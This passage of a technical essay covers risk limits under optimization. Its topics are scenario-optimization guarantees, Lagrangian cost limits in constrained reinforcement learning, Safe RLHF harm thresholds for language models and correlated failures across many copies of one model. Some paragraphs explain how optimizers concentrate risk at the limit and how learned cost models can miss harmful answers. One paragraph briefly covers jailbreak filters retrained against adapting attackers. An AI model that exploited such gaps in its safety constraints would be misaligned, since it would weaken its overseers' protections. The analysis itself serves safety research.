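C(*k* + *d* − 1, *k*) · Σ C(N, *i*) · ε^*i* · (1 − ε)^(N − *i*) ≤ β, summed from *i* = 0 to *k* + *d* − 1.

The theorem assumes that the final design fails in every discarded sample. The factor in front of the sum accounts for the freedom to choose which samples to discard.

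Campi and Garatti first fix which *k* samples to discard, say the first *k*. The design then depends only on the other N − *k* samples, so the discarded ones are independent tests of it. A design with risk *v* fails all *k* tests with probability *v*^*k*. Combining this with the basic theorem gives the chance that this choice of discards produces a design whose risk exceeds ε. They then add up these chances over all C(N, *k*) choices, and the total simplifies to the formula above.

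Because the total includes every possible choice of samples to discard, the guarantee holds for any choice the optimizer makes. The optimizer can discard greedily, at each step removing the sample whose removal most improves the objective, or search all combinations for the best. Even a rule designed to pick the riskiest choice would meet the bound.

For the flood wall, *d* and the factor are both 1. With 10,000 sampled years, a 1% limit and a 5% chance of error, the engineer may discard the 83 highest floods. If each year's highest flood follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one metre, discarding them lowers the wall's average height from 9.8 metres to 4.8.

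Campi and Garatti fit a cubic curve to 2,000 random points and surround the curve with the narrowest strip that contains all the points. They then discard points greedily, with β set to one in ten billion for each row.

| Points discarded | Width of strip | Bound on the risk of missing a new point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.08 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 4.32 | 3.1% |
| 30 | 3.46 | 5.1% |
| 60 | 2.54 | 7.5% |
| 90 | 2.06 | 9.7% |

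The first ten discards narrow the strip by 1.76 units. The last ten narrow it by only 0.08, but an optimizer with a 10% limit would still make them.

With 90 discards, the strip misses 4.5% of the sampled points, but the bound only guarantees a miss rate of at most 9.7% on new points. Part of the gap comes from the factor that accounts for choosing the discards, which is about three million here. *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2020) removes this factor by discarding samples in batches of *d*, where each batch includes all the samples that currently limit the design. Its formula would give a bound of about 8.4% for 90 discards, but the optimizer would have less freedom to choose which samples to discard.

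More data also closes the gap. As N grows, the fraction of samples that the optimizer may discard approaches ε. Campi and Garatti illustrate this with a one-number problem like the flood wall and a 20% limit. A design based on 15 samples with no discards has an average risk of about 6%, while one based on 552 samples with 93 discards has an average risk of 17%. Each has about a 3.5% probability of exceeding the limit. The larger sample therefore gives no more assurance that the risk is within the limit, because the optimizer uses the added precision to improve performance.

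### The discarded samples are the most restrictive ones

The theorem limits how often the design fails, but not how badly. In the flood example, the highest flood in the sample would overtop the lower wall by about five metres, and the guarantee would be the same if it were five centimetres.

As in the packing argument, the optimizer discards the scenarios that cost the most to satisfy. Discarding 83 floods at random would usually leave the highest one in the sample, so the wall would have to be just as high. The engineer saves money only by discarding the highest floods, which are also the most dangerous.

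Kanamori and Takeda (2010), in *Worst-Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty*, derive a separate upper bound on how far a design can exceed its limit in the worst case, for the basic method without discards.

Another approach is to certify a second property after the design is finished. Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026) do this without new data in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*. They designed a controller for the sideways motion of an aircraft, using 2,000 samples of its uncertain physical properties. Only four samples determined the design, so they could certify at most a 1.53% risk that a new aircraft would violate the design's constraint, which keeps the control cost below 12.04. They then asked how often the cost would exceed 9.63. A stricter constraint that guarantees this lower cost failed in 71 samples.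 Counting these together with the four that determined the design gave a bound of 6.94% on the risk of exceeding 9.63.

This method bounds the chance of violating either the original requirement or the new one. It therefore cannot show that severe failures are rarer than failures in general. A designer who wanted separate limits could reverse the order, designing against severe failures first and then certifying how often milder ones occur. For the flood wall, the designer would require that no sampled flood overtop it by more than, say, half a metre, and then bound the chance of any overtopping.

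### One risk budget, three controllers

*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) connects scenario optimization with discarded samples to conformal prediction, which sets its margins from a forecaster's past errors. It builds on a 2025 paper of the same title, which linked the two methods for problems without discarded samples.

The connection rests on a symmetry argument. Suppose the design fails in a new scenario. If the optimizer had received that scenario along with the N others, it would have either discarded it or used it as a support sample. At most *k* + *d* samples can have one of these roles, and the new scenario is as likely as any of the N + 1 to be among them. The average risk is therefore at most

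(*k* + *d*)/(N + 1).

In conformal prediction, the past errors that lie outside the chosen margin correspond to the discarded samples. The argument doesn't require convexity, but it does require that removing a sample that is neither discarded nor a support sample leaves the design unchanged. The resulting bound applies only to the average risk over possible datasets.

Calafiore also tested how much it matters where a controller uses its risk budget. The controller had to choose the largest constant input that would keep a simulated system's output below 0.7 for four steps. It predicted the output with a simplified model and left a safety margin at each step, based on the model's errors in 120 earlier trials. Discarding the largest errors at a step shrinks that step's margin. Three versions of the controller each discarded six errors and had the same total budget of 22% for errors beyond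 the margins, but they divided the discards and the budget differently among the steps.

| Allocation | Discards at steps 1 to 4 | Permitted risk at steps 1 to 4 | Average input | Average final output | Average probability of exceeding 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing risk | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% | 0.3491 | 0.4190 | 0.0174 |
| Uniform risk | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 5.5% each | 0.3331 | 0.4004 | 0.0123 |
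| Decreasing risk | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 7%, 6%, 5%, 4% | 0.2373 | 0.2923 | 0.0025 |

The increasing-risk allocation allowed a 47% larger input and a 43% higher final output than the decreasing-risk one, but its output exceeded the limit seven times as often. A constant input raises the output over time, so the output comes closest to the limit at the last step. Reducing the margin at that step lets the controller apply a larger input, while reducing it at the first step makes little difference.

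The overall certificate hardly distinguishes the three controllers. All have the same 22% budget, and for each the true error exceeded at least one margin in about 6% of trials. An optimizer that could choose the allocation would pick the increasing-risk one, even though, compared with the uniform allocation, its input is only 5% larger and it exceeds the limit about 40% more often.

All three probabilities are far below 22%. Calafiore's rule relies on Boole's inequality, which overstates the total, and the margins also count harmless errors, where the output is lower than predicted.

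### Where the samples come from

The theorem holds for any distribution, but the samples must be independent draws from the distribution that the system will face. If they come from a simulator, the guarantee applies only to the simulator. If a river's wet years come in clusters, a thousand consecutive years contain less information than a thousand independent ones.

The design can also change the distribution. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, study a filter that blocks jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a language model's safeguards. Attackers change their prompts in response to each new filter, so a filter built from past attacks has a guarantee only against attacks on the previous filter. Zhu and Han repeatedly deploy a filter, collect the new attacks and optimize again. They prove that this process converges if, among other conditions, the choice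 of filter affects the attacks weakly enough. In their simulation, the filter and the attacks stabilized.

### Without convexity

Convexity ensures that at most *d* samples determine the design. Geng and Xie point out that a nonconvex problem can have more support samples than adjustable numbers, so the designer may not know in advance how many samples are needed.

Later versions of the theory let the designer solve the problem first and then find the smallest set of samples that would produce the same design on its own. The bound on the risk rises with the size of this set. Carè and colleagues use a version that doesn't require convexity. It requires that the design not depend on the order of the samples, that it stay the same when samples in which it is already safe are added, and that it change when a sample in which it fails is added.

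The resulting bound can be very loose. In the thousand-scenario plant, each guard is a yes-or-no choice, so the problem is not convex. Suppose the owners draw 10,000 sampled years and guard against every scenario that appears. They will almost certainly see nearly all 1,000 scenarios, and the average risk from the unseen ones is about 0.005%. But reproducing the list of guards takes one sample for each scenario on it, or about 1,000 of the 10,000. The certified risk is therefore above 10%, about 2,000 times the true average.

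### After a redesign

The guarantee also requires the designer to define the problem before looking at the samples. Suppose an engineer finds the wall too expensive and adds a spillway shaped to suit the sampled floods. Those floods have then influenced both the choice of problem and its solution, but the theorem accounts only for their influence on the solution. The engineer would need new samples for the redesigned system.

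Alternatives are easier to cover when they are planned in advance. Campi and Garatti compare ten different numbers of discards on the same data and add up their chances of error, which total one in a billion for the whole table. Reducing β, the chance of error, requires few extra samples. An engineer could therefore list a thousand possible designs of the whole system in advance, allow each a one-in-ten-billion chance of error, and keep the total below one in a million.

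Geng and Xie describe a less careful practice in which the designer solves the problem and then calculates the bound. If the bound is too high, the designer adds scenarios and solves again until it is low enough. As with repeated safety tests, the designer has to divide the permitted chance of error among the attempts.

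## Where do reinforcement learning agents settle under a cost limit?

In the scenario approach, a designer solves one optimization problem and gets one design, whereas a reinforcement learning agent changes its policy gradually over thousands of updates, usually without knowing in advance which policies meet the limit. The standard way to impose a cost limit on an agent is to penalize it for cost and keep adjusting the penalty. This adjustment pushes the average cost towards the limit from both sides, although many agents finish training well above or well below it.

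### How the charge adjusts

The charge is the Lagrange multiplier λ, and training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its average cost per episode, J_C.
2. Raise λ if J_C is above the limit *d*, and lower it if J_C is below *d*.
3. Change the policy slightly to increase reward − λ · cost.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write the second step as

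λ_new = max(0, λ + K · (J_C − *d*)),

where K sets the size of the step. The simulated warehouse robot followed a rule of this kind. As in that case, λ stops changing at a positive value only when J_C equals *d*. Otherwise it can rest only at zero, with the cost below the limit.

In the thousand-scenario plant, let λ be the charge for each 0.1 percentage point of risk. The system then drops every guard that costs more than λ. Suppose that after each round λ rises by half a unit for every unguarded scenario above the permitted ten, or falls by half a unit for every one below. If λ starts at 1,000, every guard is in place and the plant has no risk. Over the next rounds the number of unguarded scenarios goes from 0 to 5, 8, 9, 9 and 10, and λ then stays at 990.5. The rule moved the plant away from its risk-free first plan only because some of the allowance was unused.

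Stooke and colleagues call the limit a "setpoint", the control engineering term for the value a controller should maintain. A thermostat set to 20 degrees heats a room that is at 18 and cools one that is at 22.

### Oscillation and how to damp it

If λ changes by two units per scenario instead of half a unit, the plant never settles. At λ = 1,000 it has no unguarded scenarios, so λ falls to 980. The system then drops twenty guards, and λ goes back up to 1,000. The risk alternates between 0% and 2%, averaging exactly 1%.

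The plant oscillates because each correction is too large, but learning agents can oscillate even with small corrections because their policies respond slowly. The penalty weight λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The high penalty then pushes the cost well below the limit, and λ falls until the cost exceeds the limit again. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or overshoot in most of the environments of Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots pursue goals among hazards.

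Control engineers call the standard rule *integral* control, because λ adds up past errors. Stooke and colleagues add two terms that are common in industrial controllers, which gives *PID* (proportional-integral-derivative) control:

λ = max(0, K_P · (J_C − *d*) + K_I · I + K_D · max(0, latest rise in J_C)).

I is the running total of J_C − *d*, kept at or above zero. The proportional term depends only on the current excess, so it shrinks as soon as the cost falls. The derivative term raises the penalty while the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit.

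In a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, adding the proportional term damped the oscillations at four different limits and kept the reward high. A much larger K_I also removed the oscillations, but λ then jumped between extremes in response to noise, and the robot earned less reward. PID control changes how the cost approaches the limit but not where it can settle, because the integral term still stays constant at a positive value only when J_C equals *d*.

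### Final costs on a standard benchmark

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended Safety Gym in *Safety-Gymnasium* and compared eight constrained learning methods on 26 single-robot tasks, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. When PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, ignored cost, it exceeded the limit on every task, incurring 1.3 to 38 times the permitted cost. An optimal policy that respects the limit should therefore use all of the permitted cost on all 26 tasks.

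The table sorts the tasks by the final average cost of five of the methods. The first three add a multiplier to either PPO or a related algorithm, TRPO. The other two, CPO and PCPO, are projection methods, which correct each policy update so that the new policy should stay within the limit.

| Method | More than 10% above the limit | Within 10% of it | From half the limit to 10% below it | Less than half the limit |
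|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with multiplier | 7 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 10 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 9 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| CPO | 10 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| PCPO | 10 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

Only 14 of the 130 results are within 10% of the limit, while 46 are more than 10% above it and 41 are less than half of it. A trained agent's cost can therefore be far above or far below its limit. This doesn't refute the exchange argument, because that argument concerns optimal policies.

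Some of the agents with low costs achieved almost nothing. On a task where a four-legged robot has to walk to a goal, PPO with a PID multiplier ended with zero cost and about zero reward. Elsewhere, using the allowance brought little benefit. On a running task with a speed limit, PPO with a multiplier earned 44% of the unconstrained reward at almost no cost, while TRPO with a multiplier used the whole allowance and earned 43%.

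Ji and colleagues report that, during training, the PID version spent less time far above the limit than the ordinary multiplier did, and that CPO's costs stayed closer to the limit than those of PPO with a multiplier. Neither advantage is clear in the final results. The PID version ended above the limit on 11 tasks and the ordinary multiplier on 7. On the speed-limited tasks, 4 of the 48 results in their table are above the limit, including one at 2.38 times the limit, although Ji and colleagues write that every method kept its average cost within it.

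In another test, several agents jointly controlled one robot. A multiplier method used at most 2% of the allowance on six of the seven reported tasks.

### Averages that hide bad episodes

An agent whose average cost is within the limit can still have many episodes far above it. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated car to reach a goal next to an unsafe area, where each time step inside the area adds one unit of cost. They set the limit to the average cost of an unconstrained agent, which was 19.88 for the car. They give a limit of 20 for another robot on the same task, so the car's limit was about 20. The figures come from data logged during training.

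| Method | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 19.88 | 52 | 68 | 2.96 |
| Multiplier | 16.65 | 51 | 64 | 2.91 |
| PID multiplier | 13.72 | 48 | 83 | 2.91 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 | 2.91 |
| CVaR limit | 1.02 | 0 | 39 | 2.72 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 2.81 |

With the ordinary multiplier, the average cost was well below the limit of 20, but one episode in ten had a cost of at least 51, almost the same as with no limit. The limit would allow even 39% of episodes to have a cost of 51 if the rest had a cost of zero. PID control lowered the average further, but its worst 1% of episodes had the highest costs in the table.

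In another task, where the agent balances a double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues found that agents with a limit on average cost prioritized performance from some starting positions and safety from others. An optimizer can concentrate risk on particular starting positions, just as a hospital scheduler can concentrate it on particular patients.

A robot-arm task in the same paper is one of the clearest examples of an agent settling at its limit. With a cost limit of 10, CPO had an average cost of 9.95, compared with 18.15 for an unconstrained agent. A tenth of CPO's episodes had a cost of 11.69 or more. The multiplier methods did not converge on this task.

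### Showing the agent its remaining budget

Sootla and colleagues' remedy is to apply the budget to every episode and let the agent see how much of it is left. The remaining budget *z* starts at *d* and falls with each cost:

z_new = *z* − cost of the latest step.

The agent receives *z* along with its other observations. It earns its ordinary score while *z* is at least zero and incurs a large fixed penalty at every step once *z* is negative. An agent that has used most of its budget can therefore learn to be careful for the rest of the episode. Sootla and colleagues prove that as the penalty grows, the best attainable value approaches that of the best policy that keeps each episode within budget with probability one.

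This method, Sauté, stops low-cost episodes from offsetting high-cost ones, but the agent still has a reason to use up each episode's budget. On the double pendulum, with a budget of 40, average costs were between 37.6 and 38.4 across six penalty sizes, and the 95% quantile never exceeded 39.7. Without *z* in its observations, the agent left more of the budget unused and balanced the pendulum less well.

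The car, by contrast, incurred almost none of the cost it was allowed. It scored only about 3% lower than the agent with the ordinary multiplier, so the 16 units of cost which that agent incurred per episode had raised its score very little.

An operator can also change the budget after training. Sootla and colleagues trained one set of policies on random budgets between 5 and 100, and these policies stayed within budgets of 40, 60 and 80 without retraining. However, the guarantee applies only to an ideal policy with an infinite penalty, and the trained robots in Safety Gym still exceeded the budget in a few episodes. The method also doesn't prevent violations during training.

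### Setting the limit lower than necessary

If a multiplier pulls the cost towards the limit, a developer can lower the cost by lowering the limit. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) used a limit of 2.0 on Safety-Gymnasium tasks where the usual limit is 25. Its agent learns a world model from experience and uses it to predict the reward and cost of possible actions.

Huang and colleagues wanted costs near zero, but a limit of exactly zero caused problems when the agent worked from camera images. The learned model predicted small positive costs even in completely safe situations, so planning could reject every course of action. With a low limit of 2.0, the agents reached nearly zero cost, probably in part because of the same overestimates. A more accurate cost model might therefore let them take more risk under the same limit.

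How much reward this caution sacrifices depends on the task. On a simulated racetrack with barriers, SafeDreamer's average cost was 0.43, compared with 56.36 for a similar agent with no cost limit, and its reward was 21% lower. In a driving game that counts skidding as a cost, it cut the cost from 580 to 0.04 and lost only 1.5% of the reward. When Huang and colleagues tried several limits on one navigation task, lower limits brought the cost closer to zero and tended to reduce the reward. They also note that multiplier methods without a world model often exceed limits near zero, or meet them without completing the task.

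### What the convergence proofs cover

Many proofs about these methods concern the average over training. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, study an agent that must estimate its safety threshold from experience. They prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, its total violation over T episodes grows at most in proportion to √T, so the bound on the average violation per episode shrinks tenfold when the number of episodes grows a hundredfold.

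This total counts safe episodes as negative violations, so they offset the unsafe ones. The plant that alternates between 0% and 2% risk has a total violation of zero after every second round. Its owners could meet the 1% bound on average by running a plan drawn at random from all of training. If they keep the last plan, it may be the one with a 2% risk.

Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result about the last policy. They stabilise training by subtracting (ω/2) · λ² from the combined objective, where ω is a small positive number. The update then becomes

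λ_new = max(0, λ + K · (J_C − *d* − ωλ)).

λ now rests at a positive value only where J_C = *d* + ωλ, which is slightly above the limit. Montenegro and colleagues prove that the last policy's expected violation is at most 4ε + ωλ*, where ε measures how far training is from convergence and λ* is the multiplier at the optimum of the original problem. A developer who wants no violation can lower the limit by this amount.

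Halving the error takes roughly 16 to 64 times as many updates if the agent estimates its gradients from samples and the developer shrinks ω along with ε. The proof assumes that if no small change can improve a policy much, that policy is close to the best one available. This holds for some simple policies in problems with few states and actions, but it may not hold for a large neural network. The proof covers limits on expected cost and does not extend in general to limits on CVaR or on the probability of an overrun.

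### Language models under a harm limit

*Safe RLHF* (2023) applied the multiplier method to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. It uses one set of comparisons to train a reward model that scores helpfulness, and another to train a cost model that scores harmfulness. Training then maximises the language model's expected helpfulness score, using a multiplier to keep its expected harmfulness score below a threshold. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

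The method reduced measured harm in *BeaverTails* (2023), lowering a small language model's cost scores on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. It is harder to tell whether the cost settles at the threshold. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports a run of only 20 training steps, in which λ rose while the cost was above the threshold and fell once the cost dropped below it. A falling λ shifts the objective back towards helpfulness, so the cost might have risen again if training had continued.

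The same paper's comparison of thresholds provides stronger evidence. With looser thresholds, the trained model's answers were more helpful and less harmless. The model therefore used at least some of the extra allowance, though not necessarily all of it.

Several variants change how λ moves, and some of them also change where it can rest:

- *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which trains models that also read images, updates the logarithm of λ. λ then always stays positive, so it can rest only where the cost equals the threshold. If the cost stays lower, λ keeps drifting towards zero.
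- *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a maximum for λ. If the shadow price of harm is above the maximum, the cost can stay above the threshold. In the plant, capping λ at 900 units would leave 100 scenarios unguarded, at a risk of 10%.
- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty. In general, a large enough fixed penalty on harm above the threshold still leaves the optimum at the threshold, whereas a large enough penalty on all harm can push it lower.

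A limit on average cost may hide even more harmful behavior in a language model than in a robot. A robot's safe episode has a cost of zero, but a harmless answer can have a negative cost, which offsets the cost of a harmful one. If nine answers score −1 and one scores 9, the average is zero, so the set meets a limit of zero despite the harmful answer. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) therefore counts an answer as safe only if its own cost is at most zero.

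*Safe RLHF* also gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out, and that paper adds a Seldonian safety guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) aims to guarantee convergence for the final model rather than for the average over training.

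All these limits apply to scores from a learned cost model, so a harmful answer that the cost model rates as harmless doesn't count toward the limit. The scores also have no natural unit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* sets its threshold at 1.495 because that value gave a good balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. A threshold chosen this way already reflects how much helpfulness the developers were willing to give up, and we can't infer from it how many harmful answers the language model may produce.

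## What happens when many copies take the same permitted risk?

Developers usually train or design a policy once and then run many copies of it. A bound on each copy's probability of failure limits the average number of failures across the fleet, but it doesn't limit how many copies fail together.

Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, so that ten fail on average. If the failures are independent, the yearly number has a standard deviation of about 3.1, and more than 25 copies fail in fewer than one year in 50,000. If instead all the copies fail in the same scenario, each year has a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of 1,000. The average is still ten, but the standard deviation is 99.5. Over a century, there is a 63% chance of at least one year in which every copy fails.

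Most fleets fall between these extremes. If any two copies' failures have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number of failures among *n* copies is

*n* · *p*(1 − *p*) · (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where *p* is each copy's failure probability. Because *n* multiplies ρ, a correlation that looks negligible between two copies matters a great deal in a large fleet. With 1,000 copies, a correlation of just 1% raises the standard deviation from 3.1 to 10.4.

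### Shared policy, shared input, contagion

A shared policy gives every copy the same weaknesses, but this alone doesn't make them fail at the same time. If valves jam at different plants in different years, identical plants still fail independently. But any error in their certificate applies to every plant. If the true risk is 2% at one plant, it is 2% at all of them, and the fleet averages twenty failures a year instead of ten.

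A shared input, such as a regional flood or a faulty software update, reaches many copies at once, but only the vulnerable ones fail together. The worst years therefore require both a common weakness and a common trigger.

Contagion means that one failure causes others, as when a power plant shuts down and overloads its neighbours. It also raises the average number of failures. If each failure triggers half a further failure on average, ten initial failures lead to about twenty in total. A certificate that treats each plant in isolation leaves out the roughly ten failures caused by contagion.

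### Separate optimizers, same weaknesses

Suppose 1,000 owners each run the thousand-scenario plant, and each year one scenario strikes all the plants. If each owner left ten scenarios unguarded at random, any two plants would have about a 10% chance of sharing an unguarded scenario. Each year's scenario would then harm about ten plants, with a standard deviation of 3.1, the same as if the plants failed independently.

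But the optimizers all leave scenarios 991 to 1,000 unguarded, because those guards cost the most. This happens whenever the owners use the same table of costs and probabilities, even if they don't share software or talk to each other. With optimization, all 1,000 plants therefore fail together once a century, instead of about ten failing every year. The investors in Basak and Shapiro's model likewise all leave the same market states uninsured.

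### How engineers model common causes

Engineers call the failure of several components from a shared cause a *common-cause* or *common-mode failure*. To analyze these failures, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) groups components that are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Copies of one policy would usually be similar in at least mission and manufacturer.

The simplest model, the *beta-factor model*, assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that disable the whole group. If two backup pumps each fail with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is approximately

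β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

With *p* = 1% and β = 10%, the chance that both pumps fail is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.108%. If the pumps failed independently, it would be 0.01%. A third pump would reduce the risk only to about 0.1%, because it doesn't protect against the shared causes. In the fleet of 1,000 copies, β = 10% gives a 0.1% chance each year that every copy fails, and the standard deviation of the number of yearly failures is about 31.

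Nuclear engineers estimate such numbers from accident records. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the American practice of estimating what share of failure events disable exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. For one type of failure in pairs of motor-driven pumps, about 1.1% of events disable both pumps. The share is 3.5% for events with environmental causes, such as debris or extreme temperatures. Since an event that disables both pumps counts as two pump failures, the 1.1% corresponds to a β of about 2%.

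Common-cause events in American nuclear plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues point out that this decline makes the estimates harder to update. The records also cover one reactor at a time, so they don't show how often a single cause disables equipment at two reactors on the same site. The NRC also warns that uncertainties in the method may lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failures.

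### Programs that different people wrote

Software engineers have tried to avoid shared weaknesses by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority will rarely be wrong. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran all of them on the same million random cases.

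Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Some mistakes were common because parts of the problem were hard. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so shared teachers can't explain them all.

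Knight and Leveson caution that they tested only one small program, and that voting may help even when failures are correlated. Some proponents of the method disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse critics of misstating what they had done.

A recent replication supports the original finding. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to five AI coding agents, which ran various language models and wrote in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. In a million cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times if their failures had been independent. Many calculated the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains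 them. Changing the agent or the programming language often made no difference. When two programs in different languages both had failures, they failed in exactly the same cases in more than half of the pairs.

Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group only 419 times. Groups failed less because voting removes mistakes that only one member makes, but it can't remove a mistake that two of the three share.

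Testers cannot establish that very reliable systems fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, both will fail together about once in 100 million runs, so testers would need several hundred million runs to see a few joint failures. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that neither experiments nor subjective arguments can justify assuming independence at the level of reliability that life-critical software needs.

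### Language models that make the same mistakes

Companies that use different language models may still share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

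Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But even after the researchers accounted for these factors, the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided. Owners who each choose the best available model may therefore end up with similar weaknesses even if they buy from different companies.

Other tests show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Possible reasons it gives are overlapping training data and similar training from human feedback. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered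 correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

Asking one model many times has a similar limit. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates from 15 models. Each model's repeated answers to a question varied almost independently around their average, so combining them removed most of the variation. But the average was often wrong, and different models' averages tended to be wrong in the same direction. The correlation between their errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values.

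Some of this agreement may come from the tests. If an answer key contains an error, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, so the models appear to share a mistake. This would inflate agreement most among the most accurate models. Even models that do share a weakness cause simultaneous harm only if they receive the same difficult input at about the same time.

Even a precise measurement of the correlation between pairs of systems isn't enough to predict how often all of them will fail together. Suppose three systems each fail 1% of the time, and any two of them fail together 0.1% of the time. With these figures, all three could fail together 0.1% of the time, if every joint failure involves all three, or never, if every joint failure involves exactly two.

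In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves this point in general and measures how much it matters. All 67 models in the study were wrong together on 5.2% of the mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted 2.3%. Only 17 problems were missed by every model, so the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%, but even 3% exceeds the prediction.

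### Markets in which everyone follows the same rule

Financial markets also allow contagion, because each investor's trades change the prices that the others face. Basak and Shapiro extended their model to a whole market in which some investors have a value-at-risk limit and others have none. Stock prices in this model fluctuated more when the market was down, and less when it was up, than they did when no investor had a limit.

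As described earlier, constrained investors gamble by buying more stocks after the market has fallen. One investor who does this has little effect on prices, but many who do it together make the market more volatile. Basak and Shapiro suggest this may help explain the large losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998, when many of them apparently used value-at-risk models.

Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg (2002), in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, reach a more favourable conclusion with a modified model. Value-at-risk limits usually made their market less volatile and severe losses less likely. But when half the investors were under a limit that allowed a 5% chance of ending below the floor, market losses of more than 25% became more likely than with no limit. Extreme losses also became more likely when the floor was very high or when investors spent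 a large share of their wealth.

When the permitted probability was zero, constrained investors never switched to gambling, and the market was calmer than without a limit. The danger in this model therefore comes from how investors use the permitted failures. Both papers study simplified theoretical markets, so they show how such limits could destabilise prices but not how often they do.

Measures that make each bank safer can also make joint failure more likely, even when prices don't change. Suppose two banks own different assets, and each bank can absorb a loss of up to 9 units. Each asset independently has a 9% chance of losing 10 units and a 1% chance of losing 30. Each bank then has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1%.

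If the banks diversify by swapping half of their assets, a loss of 10 units on one asset costs each bank only 5, and both survive. But both banks fail if either asset loses 30 units or if both assets lose 10, which has a probability of 1.99% + 0.81%, or 2.8%. An inspector who examined each bank separately would see its risk fall from 10% to 2.8% and approve, although the chance of losing both banks has nearly tripled.

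### A budget for the whole fleet

A regulator could set a limit for the fleet as well as for each copy, but some obvious limits don't help. A cap on the average number of failures allows independent and simultaneous failures equally, since both average ten a year. A cap on the chance that any copy fails would give an optimizer a reason to make the failures coincide. If all 1,000 plants have the same unguarded scenarios and face the same events, that chance is 1%. If they fail independently, each plant would have to reduce its risk to about 0.001% to meet the same cap.

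A limit on simultaneous failures works better. Suppose each plant keeps its 1% bound, all plants face the same scenario each year, and the regulator caps the number of plants that any one scenario may harm. The optimizer must then leave different scenarios unguarded at different plants. With a cap of 100, for example, one group of 100 plants leaves scenarios 991 to 1,000 unguarded, another group of 100 leaves 981 to 990 unguarded, and so on, down to a group that leaves 901 to 910 unguarded.

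| Most plants that may fail together | Scenarios unguarded somewhere | Average yearly saving per plant | Chance of a year with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
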